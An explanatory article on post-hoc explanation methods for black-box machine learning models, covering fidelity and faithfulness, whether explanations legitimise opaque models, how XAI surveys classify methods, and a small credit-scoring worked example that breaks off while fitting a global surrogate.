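# Post-hoc explanation of black-box models: how the methods are classified and whether explanation legitimises the models

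## Black boxes, explanations and what explanations are meant to justify

Post-hoc explanation methods explain a machine learning model's outputs in a separate step after training. They are part of explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) and are used on black boxes, which are models whose route from input to output people cannot follow. Lenders, hospitals and courts use such models for important decisions about people, who may want to know the reasons for their results. A post-hoc method gives them some answer without altering the model. Researchers disagree about whether that answer helps people scrutinise the model or only makes them more willing to accept it.

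### Complexity and secrecy

Suppose a lender trains a model on the records of past borrowers. The model takes an applicant's income, debts, payment history and several hundred other features and returns a probability of default. The lender refuses everyone whose probability exceeds 20%. The model averages the outputs of a thousand decision trees, each a branching series of yes-or-no tests. The engineers can read any single tree, but they cannot explain to a refused applicant, in terms useful to either of them, why the probability was 31%, because nobody can keep track of a thousand trees at once.

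Another lender might use a one-page scorecard, with points for each year without a missed payment and deductions for each recent loan, and keep it secret. The applicant still can't tell how the decision was made, though anyone who saw the page would understand it. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, uses the term black box both for functions too complicated for anyone to comprehend and for functions that a company keeps proprietary. Publishing the scorecard would make it fully understandable, but publishing the thousand trees would do almost nothing for the applicant. As Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations*, a full specification of a model and its training data might count as a complete explanation, yet no human recipient could make sense of it. Post-hoc explanation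 is a response to complexity, so a company that offers one for a model that is merely secret has chosen to disclose less than it could.

Real credit scores mix the two. SCHUFA is a German credit agency whose scores banks, telecommunications firms and retailers consult before they sign a contract. According to taz's *Urteil des Bundesgerichtshofs* (2026), its old score drew on around 100 criteria and was reputed to be a black box. In March 2026 the agency presented a replacement with twelve criteria. The points for each criterion add up to a score on a scale from 100 to 999, and SCHUFA says consumers can do the sum themselves without statistical expertise. Publishing the score could help consumers only after the agency had simplified it.

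In September, NDR and the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* found that SCHUFA runs other models alongside the public one. *Neuer Schufa-Score* (Hesse, 2026) describes some of these as more complex and mentions a separate score for mortgages. SCHUFA rejects the criticism (Rhein-Zeitung, *Berechnung zu Kreditwürdigkeit*, 2026). According to taz, Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled in October that consumers should get information when a score endangers a contract. An applicant who can recompute the public score exactly may still not know why they were refused a mortgage if the refusal was based on the mortgage score.

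### Explaining a model afterwards, or building one that people can follow

The alternative to explaining a black box is an interpretable model, one built so that people can follow its computation. SCHUFA's twelve-criterion score is one example. Another is a list of three if-then rules that Rudin compares with COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use in bail and parole decisions to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. Rudin reports that the three rules, which use only age and the number of past crimes, predict re-arrest as well as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 factors.

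Interpretability is harder to define in general. The strictest test Lipton (2016) proposes in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* is simulatability, which requires that a person could take the input and the model's parameters and step through every calculation in reasonable time. A linear model with thousands of features fails this test, as does a very deep decision tree, even though both types of model sound simple. A compact neural network might do better than either. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) defines opacity relative to the audience, so a model can be clear to its developers and opaque to the doctors who use it.

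Post-hoc explanation leaves the black-box model unchanged and adds a separate means of explaining it. This is often a surrogate model, a simpler model fitted to imitate the black box's outputs, which people then read in its place. Lipton compares the practice to how people explain their own decisions. Nobody can inspect the brain processes behind a colleague's decision, and those processes may be quite distinct from the ones that produce the colleague's explanation, yet the explanation is often useful. Post-hoc explanation is attractive in practice because developers can keep an opaque model, with whatever predictive performance it has, and still give some information about it.

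A local explanation covers one output, for example that this applicant's probability was 31% mainly because of two missed payments last year. A global explanation describes the model's overall behaviour, for example with a short decision tree that reproduces most of the lender's approvals and refusals. Methods also differ in the access they need. A model-agnostic method uses only inputs and outputs. An analyst could raise the applicant's stated income in steps and record the probability each time, without knowing whether the model is a neural network or a set of trees. A model-specific method uses the internals of one kind of model, for example by working backwards through a neural network's layers to calculate how strongly the output responds to each input. Outsiders such as journalists and auditors can usually use only model-agnostic methods, and only if the company lets them submit inputs.

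### Fidelity and faithfulness

The obvious test of a surrogate is to run it and the black box on the same inputs and count how often they agree. Write $f$ for the black box, $g$ for the surrogate and $x_1, \dots, x_n$ for the test inputs. Then

$$\text{fidelity}(g,f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{I}\left[g(x_i)=f(x_i)\right]$$

where $\mathbb{I}$ equals 1 if the two outputs match and 0 if they do not. *Evaluating Explainability in Machine Learning Predictions through Explainer-Agnostic Metrics* (2023) gives the measure in this form for models that sort inputs into classes. Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, describe it as an ordinary accuracy score in which the black box's outputs take the place of the true answers. A surrogate can therefore have perfect fidelity to a model that is usually wrong.

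If a surrogate matches the lender's model on 940 of 1,000 applications, its fidelity is 0.94, but that figure depends on which applications are in the test. If the lender approves 94% of applicants, a surrogate that approves everybody also scores 0.94, even though it is wrong about every refusal, which is where people want explanations. Researchers have ways to address this. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, records that some compute fidelity separately for each class, and that for local surrogates they compute it only over inputs close to the one in question. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) includes the choice of inputs in the definition. It averages the squared gap between the surrogate's and the model's probabilities over a stated distribution of inputs, so anyone quoting the result has to say which inputs it covers.

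Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model computes, beyond agreeing with its outputs. Rudin illustrates the difference with a model that predicts re-arrest from age and criminal history and does not use race. Both features are correlated with race in the American data, so a surrogate could imitate the model fairly accurately with a rule that predicts arrest for Black defendants. The surrogate would have good fidelity but give a false account of the computation, and a judge who read it would wrongly believe that the model uses race. Similarly, in lending, a surrogate based on postcode might match a model based on income for nearly all past applicants. An applicant who moved house because of the surrogate's explanation would change the surrogate's output but not the model's, so the move would not help them get a loan.

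*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) draws the same distinction between behavioural faithfulness, which means matching the model's outputs, and explanatory faithfulness, which means matching its internal mechanism step by step. Many papers, however, use fidelity and faithfulness as synonyms, as *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) notes, and common measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Faithfulness is hard to measure partly because researchers cannot directly observe a model's decision process. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) therefore treats every test of faithfulness as a proxy with its own assumptions. A faithfulness score is hard to interpret unless its author names the test used.

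Neither property has much to do with how convincing an explanation is, which Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call plausibility. Their example is a text generator trained on explanations that people have written. It will produce reasons that sound right to people but may have no connection to the model's output. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case.

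### Where the demand came from, and what people want explanations for

Expert systems, which applied rules written by human specialists, did not have this problem in the same form, because they could print the rules they had applied as a record of the computation. Trained models have no hand-written rules to print. Researchers were already fitting readable surrogates to neural networks in the mid-1990s, but two events in 2016 turned a specialist topic into a field. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, launched a programme on explainable AI, and the European Union adopted its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Many read the GDPR as giving people a right to an explanation of automated decisions, though lawyers dispute how far the right extends. Afroogh and colleagues credit the DARPA programme with bringing post-hoc methods into the mainstream but blame it for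 making interpretable models an afterthought. They add that the GDPR made explanation a compliance issue for companies.

Lipton gives a general reason for wanting explanations. Developers train a model to minimise error on past data, but its users also care about things the error score doesn't measure, such as fairness, or safety when conditions change. An explanation is supposed to address these concerns, and what it must include depends on which concern the user has.

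DARPA put trust first among the purposes of explanation, but it is the least clear of them. Lipton observes that if trust only means confidence that the model performs well, a record of accurate predictions should be enough without an explanation. Mattioli and colleagues take a more demanding view from earlier work, in which the user must understand the model's true reasoning and find that it agrees with their own idea of sound reasoning. An explanation that misrepresents the model's reasoning cannot meet that standard, even if it reassures the user.

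An explanation used for debugging can be less accurate, because developers can test the hints it gives them. Lipton recounts the case of a model that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia and gave a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. The pattern was real, because hospitals treated those patients more aggressively and fewer of them died. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed care would have withdrawn the treatment that kept them alive. A developer who gets even a rough hint that asthma lowers the predicted risk can check the model and the data, and if the hint is wrong, the developer loses little more than the time spent checking.

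People who want to contest a decision are in a weaker position, because they usually cannot test anything. Lipton argues that an explanation is useful to them only if it makes claims that could turn out to be false and somebody will change the decision when they do. The data are often the first thing to contest. Rudin calculates that if clerks get 1% of the entries wrong for COMPAS's 130 or more factors, over half of completed surveys will contain at least one error. A defendant needs to see the entries to find the mistake, because a summary of the model's general tendencies will not reveal it.

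Recourse, meaning a way to get a better result next time, requires knowing which changes would alter the output. Recourse can work against the lender's purpose. FICO, the American credit-scoring company, cites interpretability as a reason for building its scores with logistic regression, a comparatively simple statistical model. Lipton points out that borrowers can improve their debt ratio by asking for higher credit limits while spending the same amount. This raises their score without making them more able to repay.

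Companies also explain their models to comply with the law and, as Guidotti and colleagues note, to manage their liability for products they do not fully understand. An explanation that satisfies a regulator may not help an applicant. Scientists want to learn about the world through the model, but a surrogate that accurately describes most of the model's behaviour can still be a poor guide to the phenomenon being modelled. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, fitted linear surrogates to neural networks that predict numerical quantities. Some surrogates matched their network closely but failed to capture what made it predict better than simpler models. In several cases they predicted worse than a linear model trained directly on the data.

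### Four things an explanation may have to justify

An explanation is a description, but people often present it as a justification. Mattioli and colleagues identify two such arguments: that a decision is sound because it has been explained, and that using an AI system is acceptable because the system is explainable. They find both questionable, because explanations can be misleading or uninformative, and even a good explanation does not make a system trustworthy. It helps to distinguish more finely what is being justified. A lender that explains a refusal might be defending the refusal itself, the model's general way of deciding, its own choice to use the model, or its authority to decide who gets credit.

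A lender might explain a refusal by citing two missed payments. If the explanation is faithful, the payments were missed and missed payments do predict default, the lender has gone a long way towards justifying that refusal. But it has not shown how the model treats other applicants. Guidotti and colleagues describe a program that St George's Hospital Medical School in London used to screen applicants in the 1970s and 1980s. The forms did not mention ethnicity, but the program inferred it from surnames and places of birth and lowered the chances of ethnic minority applicants. It also lowered women's chances. A truthful account of one rejected candidate's weak grades would not have exposed this, because the pattern appears only when someone compares candidates.

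A global explanation might show that the lender's model decides reasonably, but whether the lender should use it also depends on the alternatives and on what the model leaves out. Rudin's three rules are an argument against deploying COMPAS however well its vendor might explain it, and so is its failure to consider how serious the current crime is. Guidotti and colleagues cite a study of 500,000 records in which 29% of consumers had credit scores that differed by at least fifty points between three American credit bureaus. Even if each bureau explained its own score perfectly, the scores would still differ, and large sums in mortgage interest would depend on which bureau a bank consulted.

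An institution can also have good grounds for using something that nobody can explain. Afroogh and colleagues give the example of acetaminophen, a painkiller that doctors have prescribed for decades on the basis of clinical trials, although its mechanism was not fully understood. The comparison supports the use of a well-tested model. It is less helpful to a refused loan applicant, who wants to know whether the lender treated their case correctly, because good average results don't show that.

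Testing a model well and using it sensibly does not settle who should have the power to apply it. Lipton notes that someone may trust a model to forecast crime accurately and still object that its use sends more police to neighbourhoods they already patrol too heavily. He also suggests in a footnote that punishing people according to their predicted risk is wrong in most circumstances. Explaining how a risk score works could not answer that objection, because the objection is about what courts may do to people. Mattioli and colleagues likewise say that explanation methods cannot address differences in power, how the problem is framed or how responsibility is assigned. A credit agency that discloses its formula, for example, has not shown that it should hold the data or that a low score should keep someone from renting a flat.

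### Acceptance and the right to it

Legitimacy has two meanings that are often confused in this debate. Perceived legitimacy is people's acceptance of a system or decision as rightful, which researchers can measure by asking them or by observing whether they comply. A system or decision has normative legitimacy if it deserves that acceptance. Surveys cannot establish this, because people may accept an unjust procedure or reject a fair one.

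SCHUFA's reform shows that disclosure does not reliably produce acceptance. In a report on the new score, the Federation of German Consumer Organisations, vzbv (2026), collected complaints from people whose rating had dropped although their finances had not changed. One person called the drop neither transparent nor justified, even though the agency had made the score's formula public. Complaints to a consumer organisation come from dissatisfied people, so they cannot show how common this reaction is, but they do suggest that people judge a score partly by the result it gives them.

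The charge against post-hoc explanation is that it legitimises black boxes in both senses. As a claim about perception, it holds that people accept a decision more readily when they are given reasons for it, even though the model has not changed. A provider can exploit this deliberately through fairwashing, which means using explanations to make a model appear to respect an ethical value that it may violate. Lipton warns that developers may also produce misleading but plausible explanations unintentionally, by adjusting them until people are satisfied. He compares this with college admissions, where talk of "leadership" or "originality" has often disguised racial or gender discrimination.

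As a claim about normative legitimacy, the charge is that institutions use explanation as a credential. They argue that an explainable system is trustworthy and that a trustworthy system deserves to be used. The explanation then takes the place of the proper grounds for using the system, which are testing, comparison with simpler models and public debate. Rudin makes this kind of complaint when she argues that the hope of explaining black boxes helps to keep them in high-stakes use where an interpretable model could have replaced them. This version of the charge doesn't require anyone to be fooled, since an institution could cite an explanation as proof of having done its duty even if the recipient saw that it explained little.

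There is a reasonable case on the other side. Lipton cautions that demanding transparency can be a concession to institutional prejudice against new methods, and that winning doctors over with simpler models might prevent better health care later. Explanations can also damage a system's standing. Mattioli and colleagues allow that explanations can in principle uncover direct discrimination. A lender whose explanations revealed that its model relied on ethnicity would deservedly lose public acceptance. But Mattioli and colleagues also observe that a single output almost always has many possible explanations, and the lender usually chooses which one the applicant receives.

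## How surveys classify explanation methods

Researchers publish several hundred papers on explainable AI every year, and surveys sort the methods into classes. Speith (2022), in *A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods*, knew of six such taxonomies from 2021 alone. Many people enter the field through these surveys, so the classes influence which differences between methods they notice. Many taxonomies don't record whether a method's explanations are true of the model. A lender that advertises "model-agnostic feature importance", for example, tells an expert something about how it produces its explanations but not whether they are true of its model.

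### Four problems

Guidotti and colleagues sort methods first by the problem each solves. Let $f$ be the black box, $g$ a surrogate, $D$ a dataset, $x$ a single input and $M$ the explanation method. The function $\varepsilon$ turns a readable model into an explanation.

| Problem | What goes in | What comes out | In symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model explanation | The black box and a dataset | A readable model that imitates the whole black box, and an explanation drawn from it | $M(f,D)=g$, then $\varepsilon(g)=E$ |
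| Outcome explanation | The black box, a dataset and one input | A readable model that imitates the black box locally, and an explanation of one output | $M(f,D)=g_{\text{local}}$, then $\varepsilon(f,g_{\text{local}},x)=e$ |
| Inspection | The black box and a dataset | A picture or text that shows some aspect of the black box's behaviour | $M(f,D)=v$ |
| Transparent design | A dataset only | A readable model $h$ that makes the predictions itself | $L(D)=h$, where $L$ is a training procedure |

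Model explanation is global, while outcome explanation is local. The lender with the thousand trees might use an inspection method to plot the average probability of default against income. Under transparent design, it would train a scorecard instead of using the trees.

Guidotti and colleagues say that a method opens the black box if it solves any one of these problems, which is a broad use of the phrase. Transparent design has no black box among its inputs, so it replaces the black box rather than opening it. In model explanation, $\varepsilon$ takes only the surrogate $g$ as input, so the definition requires an account of the logic behind $g$. The only link to the black box is the requirement that $g$ be able to mimic it, and the definition does not specify how closely.

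The most common procedure, which Guidotti and colleagues call reverse engineering, can also work without access to the black box's internals. An analyst sends inputs to the black box, records its outputs, and trains a readable model on the pairs, treating the outputs as correct answers. Seven of the thirteen inspection methods in Guidotti and colleagues' table are model-agnostic, although at one point they describe inspection as examining the box internally. The plot of default against income is also model-agnostic, and it can be useful without showing how the trees arrive at a probability.

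Within each problem, Guidotti and colleagues sort methods by the form of the explanation, the type of black box and the type of data. The forms include decision trees, rules, feature weights, masks that highlight part of an image or text, and prototypes (typical examples). The black boxes are mostly neural networks and tree ensembles. Guidotti and colleagues found methods only for tables, images and text. Of the 54 methods in their table, 22 explain a whole model and only seven explain single outputs, even though the survey begins with what the GDPR promises individuals about automated decisions.

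Some methods work on more types of black box than the one they are listed under. Trepan, a method from 1996, builds a decision tree to explain a neural network, and the table lists it under neural networks. But Trepan only queries the network, so an analyst could use it just as well on the lender's tree ensemble. Guidotti and colleagues call such methods generalizable and mark them in a separate column. A method that measures distances between the trees of an ensemble cannot be used on a neural network, which has no trees.

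### What eleven surveys have in common

Speith reviewed eleven papers from 2019 to 2021, which he chose as representative without searching systematically. He found that they shared only three overarching distinctions: between models that are interpretable by design and post-hoc explanation, between model-agnostic and model-specific methods, and between local and global explanations.

Even these distinctions are not sharp. A decision tree counts as interpretable by design, but a very large one may need a post-hoc explanation as much as any black box does. Someone might still be able to follow one applicant's path through that tree without understanding the whole tree, so the difference between local and global explanations matters for interpretable models too. Sokol and Flach, whose paper Speith includes, add intermediate levels for explanations that cover a cohort of similar cases and for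 methods that work for one broad class of models.

Beyond the shared distinctions, Speith found four ways of building a taxonomy. Samek and Müller use one of these, sorting methods by functioning, meaning how a method gets information out of the model. Some methods alter the input slightly and measure how the output changes. Others use the model's structure, such as its gradients, which measure how strongly the output responds to each input. A third group combines several explanations into a "meta-explanation". Speith adds two classes from *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* by Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2020): changing the model's architecture to simplify it, and extracting examples.

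McDermid and colleagues sort methods by result into feature importance, surrogate models and examples. Five of the eleven papers take what Speith calls the conceptual approach and describe each method on several dimensions, usually starting with the three shared dimensions. The remaining four mix the approaches. They divide methods by stage and by access to the model, then list explanation by simplification, feature relevance, visual explanation and local explanation side by side.

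Speith thinks each approach suits a different reader. People who develop new methods will want to know how existing ones work, while people choosing a method for an application usually know what kind of result their users need. He recommends the mixed taxonomies to newcomers because they cover many methods and combine the main distinctions. But he warns that they are highly misleading, because the four classes at the bottom look mutually exclusive but overlap. "Visual" describes a format and "local" describes a scope, so a heat map of one X-ray belongs in both. Two of the mixed taxonomies even leave visual and local explanations out of the model-specific branch, although gradient-based heat maps are visual, local and model-specific. The recommendation is hard to reconcile with the warning, because newcomers are the readers least likely to notice the overlap.

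### The same method under different labels

Speith's most useful evidence is a comparison of how different surveys classify the same well-known methods. LIME explains one output by fitting a simple surrogate model around it. A counterfactual explanation states a change to the input that would have changed the output. TCAV measures how much a user-chosen concept matters to a neural network's classifications. DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients are feature attribution methods, which give each input feature a number for its share in an output. The surveys in the table are by Vilone and Longo (2021, *Classification of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods through Their Output Formats*), Angelov and colleagues, Belle and Papantonis, McDermid and colleagues, and Samek and Müller.

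| Method | Angelov and colleagues | Belle and Papantonis | McDermid and colleagues | Samek and Müller | Vilone and Longo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Surrogate model | Simplification | Feature importance (perturbation) | Surrogates | Mixed format |
| Counterfactuals | – | Local explanation | Example-based | – | – |
| TCAV | Concept model | – | – | Meta-explanation | Numerical |
| DeepLIFT | – | Feature relevance | Feature importance (perturbation) | Use of structure | Visual |
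| Integrated Gradients | – | Feature relevance | Feature importance (gradient) | Local perturbation | Visual |

Some of these disagreements are only about words. "Explanation by simplification" is another name for fitting a surrogate, and "feature relevance" means the same as "feature importance". Speith observes that a reader who doesn't know this would think the surveys put LIME in three different classes, when they put it in only two. "Simplification" is an unfortunate name because it sounds as if the method changes the black box itself.

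Other differences arise because the classes overlap. LIME alters the input, fits a surrogate to the resulting outputs and reports the surrogate's weights as the importance of the features, so a survey can correctly classify it under perturbation, surrogates or feature importance. Vilone and Longo's column differs because they classify methods by the format in which the recipient gets the explanation. Counterfactuals are treated less consistently. Belle and Papantonis list them as local explanations in their overview but discuss them in the section on simplification.

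McDermid and colleagues say that DeepLIFT works by perturbation and Integrated Gradients does not, while Samek and Müller say the reverse. Schwalbe and Finzel (2023), in *A comprehensive taxonomy for explainable artificial intelligence*, describe Integrated Gradients as averaging gradients along a path between two points in the input space. Both labels for the method are partly justified, since it uses gradients and also evaluates the model on altered inputs.

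The confusion matters outside the research literature. If a lender reports that it uses "feature importance", a regulator cannot tell whether the numbers describe a surrogate or come from calculations inside the model, and the two need different checks.

One of the three remedies Speith proposes is a combined taxonomy, which keeps the three shared dimensions and adds functioning, result and output format, along with details such as the type of input data. A method can have several values on the same dimension, so LIME can count both as a surrogate and as feature relevance. This removes most of the apparent contradictions in the table, though it doesn't settle the dispute over DeepLIFT.

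The scheme is less convincing for counterfactuals, which Speith places with TCAV under feature relevance. He suggests separating the two into subclasses, because a counterfactual uses the model's own input features and TCAV uses concepts that the user defines. But a counterfactual does not measure relevance. For example, an applicant who learns that another €3,000 of income would have secured the loan still does not know how large a part income played in the refusal.

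Speith also wants a public database for searching and comparing methods on these dimensions. Sokol and Flach's earlier fact sheets partly serve this purpose by describing a method on more than 30 dimensions. Speith's last proposal is a decision tree for choosing a method. Its first question would be whether the system already exists or could still be designed to be interpretable. Different fields could have separate trees, and a tree for life-and-death decisions might exclude methods that are acceptable elsewhere.

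### Broad surveys and detailed ones

The larger surveys differ in how they balance coverage and detail. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues cover about 400 works and use two taxonomies, one for machine learning in general and one for deep learning. Vilone and Longo started from around 170 peer-reviewed publications, added about 50 more from their references, and kept following references until they found nothing new. They sorted the methods into numeric, rule-based, textual, visual and mixed explanations. Sokol and Flach's fact sheets give the most detail about a single method. Speith thinks their list of over 30 dimensions is too long to provide an overview, but he acknowledges that they were not trying to write a taxonomy.

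Schwalbe and Finzel reviewed more than 70 surveys of explanation methods, published up to early 2021, and merged the terms into one taxonomy, which they call complete with respect to that literature. Its main branches follow the steps of building an explanation system: defining the problem, choosing the explainer and measuring the quality of the explanations. It includes properties that the shorter schemes omit, such as whether the user can ask follow-up questions and whether the explanation exposes private data.

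Schwalbe and Finzel also separate what a method explains from the form its output takes. The object of explanation can be the model's processing, its inner representations, its development during training, its uncertainty or the data. In their scheme, TCAV explains an inner representation with a prototype, and LIME explains processing with feature importance. This is clearer than a single label, but the two most careful attempts at unification still describe TCAV's result differently, since Speith had classed it as feature relevance.

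### Taxonomies from 2025 and 2026

In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, Innani, You and colleagues (2026) apply the three shared axes to models that analyse digitised tissue slides, and add a level between local and global for a region or whole slide. They describe the axes as independent but find that most methods in the field are post hoc, model-specific and local. The axes therefore do little to distinguish most of these methods from one another.

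Innani and colleagues further divide methods into five families, based on backpropagation (working backwards through the network), perturbation, features, concepts and examples. The overlaps that Speith found recur here. LIME is in the perturbation family and SHAP, which divides a prediction among the input features, is in the feature-based family, though McDermid and colleagues had put both in the same class. Innani and colleagues also group attention weights, which a model computes while producing its output, with backpropagation methods that an analyst runs afterwards. They say they do this for organisational convenience.

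In *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025) argue that most research covers only the model's output. Their framework adds the data, the set-up of the analysis, the learning process, the model's quality and the channel that communicates the explanation. Under this scheme, the lender's explanation might include where its records came from and how often the model is wrong. Paterakis and colleagues also compiled 112 questions that users might ask. These users are data scientists, data analysts and domain experts who rely on the outputs to make decisions, and do not include the refused applicant, whom the decision is about.

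Zhong (2026) makes the most substantial change with the General Framework for Generating Explanations (*GFGE*). Zhong argues that a class label alone leaves out the procedure behind an explanation, and so describes that procedure step by step. Each step has one of five roles: interpreting the data, interpreting the model, interpreting the output, carrying out additional post-hoc analysis, or selecting and wording the findings for an audience, which Zhong calls aggregation.

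Suppose the lender uses LIME to explain the model's 31% probability. Interpreting the data means stating what the features stand for. Interpreting the output means recording that probability and those the model gives for altered applications. The post-hoc analysis generates the altered applications and fits the surrogate, and aggregation turns the surrogate's weights into a sentence for the applicant. A reader of the record can see that no step interprets the model itself.

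Zhong classifies a rule by where it comes from. If the lender's model applies a rule about missed payments, extracting it counts as interpreting the model. If the rule comes from a surrogate tree, it counts as post-hoc analysis. This distinction is useful because the applicant would see the same sentence in both cases. Zhong also records each claim's source, the step that produced it, its assumptions and its limitations, and marks missing evidence as unresolved. For example, an explanation with traceable calculations might still lack evidence that the applicant could make the change it recommends.

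The framework is largely untested. Zhong compared it in detail with two earlier frameworks on only three methods, and assigned the roles alone. Zhong calls for independent coders to repeat the exercise on unfamiliar methods. There is good reason to do so, because Speith's comparison shows that experts using similar categories classified the same methods differently.

### Where mechanistic interpretability and language models fit

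Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to identify which parts of a neural network produce a behaviour, and how. Early surveys had categories for the field's predecessors. Guidotti and colleagues list the study of neuron activations as a form of inspection, and Schwalbe and Finzel have a class for methods that explain a network's inner representations, with subclasses for single units, directions in the network's internal space, and whole layers.

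On the three shared axes, this research is post hoc and model-specific, because researchers apply it to trained networks and need access to their internals. Gradient-based heat maps are classified the same way, but they indicate which parts of the input mattered. A study of a circuit, meaning a group of connected components inside the network, describes the mechanism, so its description could be false even if it predicted every output correctly.

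Zhong classifies attribution as post-hoc analysis, even when it uses the model's internals, but classifies identifying a circuit as interpreting the model, like reading a rule from a rule list. Tests of whether the circuit causes the behaviour count as post-hoc analysis. This separation is helpful, but the comparison overstates how much circuits resemble rules. Zhong's criterion for interpreting the model is that the predictor actually uses the mechanism. A rule list plainly uses its rules, whereas a proposed circuit is a hypothesis until someone tests it. An analyst who applied the criterion strictly would therefore have to run the post-hoc tests before knowing whether identifying the circuit counted as interpreting the model.

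Language models are harder to classify because they can be the model that needs explaining, the source of the explanation, or both. Schwalbe and Finzel classify models that produce text about their own outputs as self-explaining, separate from post-hoc methods. One of their examples is an image classifier trained together with a text generator. Paterakis and colleagues use a language model to reword the results of other explanation techniques for each group of users.

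Zhong's framework covers two uses of language models in explanation. If a model gives reasons for its own answer, those reasons are part of its output, and an analyst must treat them as candidate claims that need evidence from elsewhere. If a model only puts an explanation into words, it must use only claims already in the record. Zhong stresses that a readable rationale does not reveal how the model reached its decision. Under the framework, a rationale that nobody can trace to any evidence is recorded as unresolved.

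Language models have weakened classification by output format. Vilone and Longo's 2021 survey had sections on model-agnostic methods for numeric, rule-based, visual and mixed explanations, but none for textual ones. At the time, a textual explanation suggested a particular kind of model. Now a lender can use a language model to turn LIME weights or a counterfactual into a fluent paragraph, but the language model could also write a similar paragraph with no analysis behind it. An applicant can therefore no longer infer much from the format about where the reasons came from.

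### What the axes leave out

None of the three shared axes shows how far an explanation is known to be faithful. Guidotti and colleagues define fidelity carefully, but their table of methods has no column for it. The table does have columns for whether the code and data are public. Speith suggests adding fidelity as a dimension. He expects model-specific methods to be more faithful because they use the model's internals, but only as a matter of degree.

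Faithfulness is hard to include in a classification of methods because it depends on the particular use of a method. The same surrogate technique might match one lender's model on 98% of applications and another's on 70%. Schwalbe and Finzel avoid the problem by listing faithfulness as a metric for an explanation system, though they use the word interchangeably with fidelity. Innani and colleagues specify what kind of validation each family of methods needs, and define causal validity as whether the highlighted feature influences the prediction. A researcher can test this by covering the highlighted tissue and seeing whether the prediction changes, but covering it with a solid colour creates an image unlike any real slide, which distorts the result. Zhong's records include assumptions and limitations, and Zhong says that fitting a method into the framework does not make its explanations faithful.

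Surveys have paid more attention to who receives an explanation and what it is for. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues define an explainable AI as one that produces details or reasons that make its functioning clear or easy to understand for a given audience. This definition allows for the different needs of a doctor and a developer, but an explanation could meet it by being clear, even if it were false. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues adopt an earlier description of explanation from Guidotti and colleagues, which requires an accurate proxy of the decision maker, but they leave accuracy out of their own definition.

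Authors often mention purpose when they define explanation but leave it out when they classify methods. Guidotti and colleagues discuss the recipient's expertise and available time but do not sort methods by either. Schwalbe and Finzel say that designers should first establish what the explanation is for, but their paper leaves the analysis of uses and recipients out of scope. Speith cites work by Langer and colleagues that links the technical axes to people's needs. For example, someone affected by a decision is likely to want a local explanation to find out whether they were discriminated against, while a regulator is more interested in discrimination across all cases. Innani and colleagues organise their recommendations around five clinical questions, and Zhong makes the question, the audience and the context inputs to every explanation.

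The usual distinction between model-agnostic and model-specific methods also gives too little information about the access a method needs. Guidotti and colleagues ask whether the analyst can query the black box at will and whether the analyst knows all the features it uses, but they set both questions aside because they found too little research on them. Both matter to a journalist investigating a credit score, who may have only a few hundred donated records and no list of inputs. Schwalbe and Finzel note that providers may limit queries to stop people from gaming the system. A method classified as model-agnostic can therefore be unusable by anyone outside the company.

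The shared axes also omit who chose the explanation. Two lenders could use the same post-hoc, local, model-agnostic method, and one of them could try a dozen settings and send the applicant whichever result looked best. Both explanations would have the same classification. Two of Innani and colleagues' governance terms come closer to this concern. A model's use is justifiable if somebody can defend it with evidence such as clinical validation, and its outputs are contestable if pathologists and patients can challenge or override them. Both terms describe the institution around the model, but neither covers how someone selected a particular explanation.

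In Zhong's framework, an analyst, who might be a developer, a domain specialist or an auditor, interprets the evidence and decides what to present. The record has no field for the analyst's identity or interests, and it leaves out analyses that nobody entered. But the procedure produces the full record along with the explanation, so someone who had both could see which recorded findings the analyst left out of the explanation. An applicant who receives only the explanation cannot check this.

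## How the main families of method produce an explanation

With a model small enough to compute by hand, anyone can check an explanation against the model itself. Suppose the lender scores applications from three yes-or-no facts:

$$f(I,D,P)=0.2+0.3\,I D+0.4\,P$$

$I$ is 1 if the applicant has a high income, $D$ is 1 if they have low debt, and $P$ is 1 if they live in a postcode the lender favours. Otherwise each is 0. The lender approves the loan if the score is 0.5 or more.

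| High income ($I$) | Low debt ($D$) | Favoured postcode ($P$) | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | Refuse |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | Refuse |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | Refuse |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | Approve |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 | Approve |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 | Approve |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | Approve |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | Approve |

High income and low debt raise the score only when an applicant has both. A favoured postcode always adds 0.4, which is enough for approval by itself. The applicant in this example has a high income, high debt and an unfavoured postcode, so $I=1$, $D=0$ and $P=0$. The score is 0.2 and the lender refuses the loan. If all eight combinations are equally common, the average score is 0.475.

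This formula needs no post-hoc explanation, but it is a useful example because the main explanation methods work on it much as they do on a large model, and anyone can compare the methods' results with the table.

### Global surrogates

A global surrogate can be as simple as a linear model. Fitting one to the scores of all eight combinations by least squares, which minimises the sum of squared errors, gives

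$$g(I,D,P)=0.125+0.15\,I+0.15\,D+0.4\,P$$

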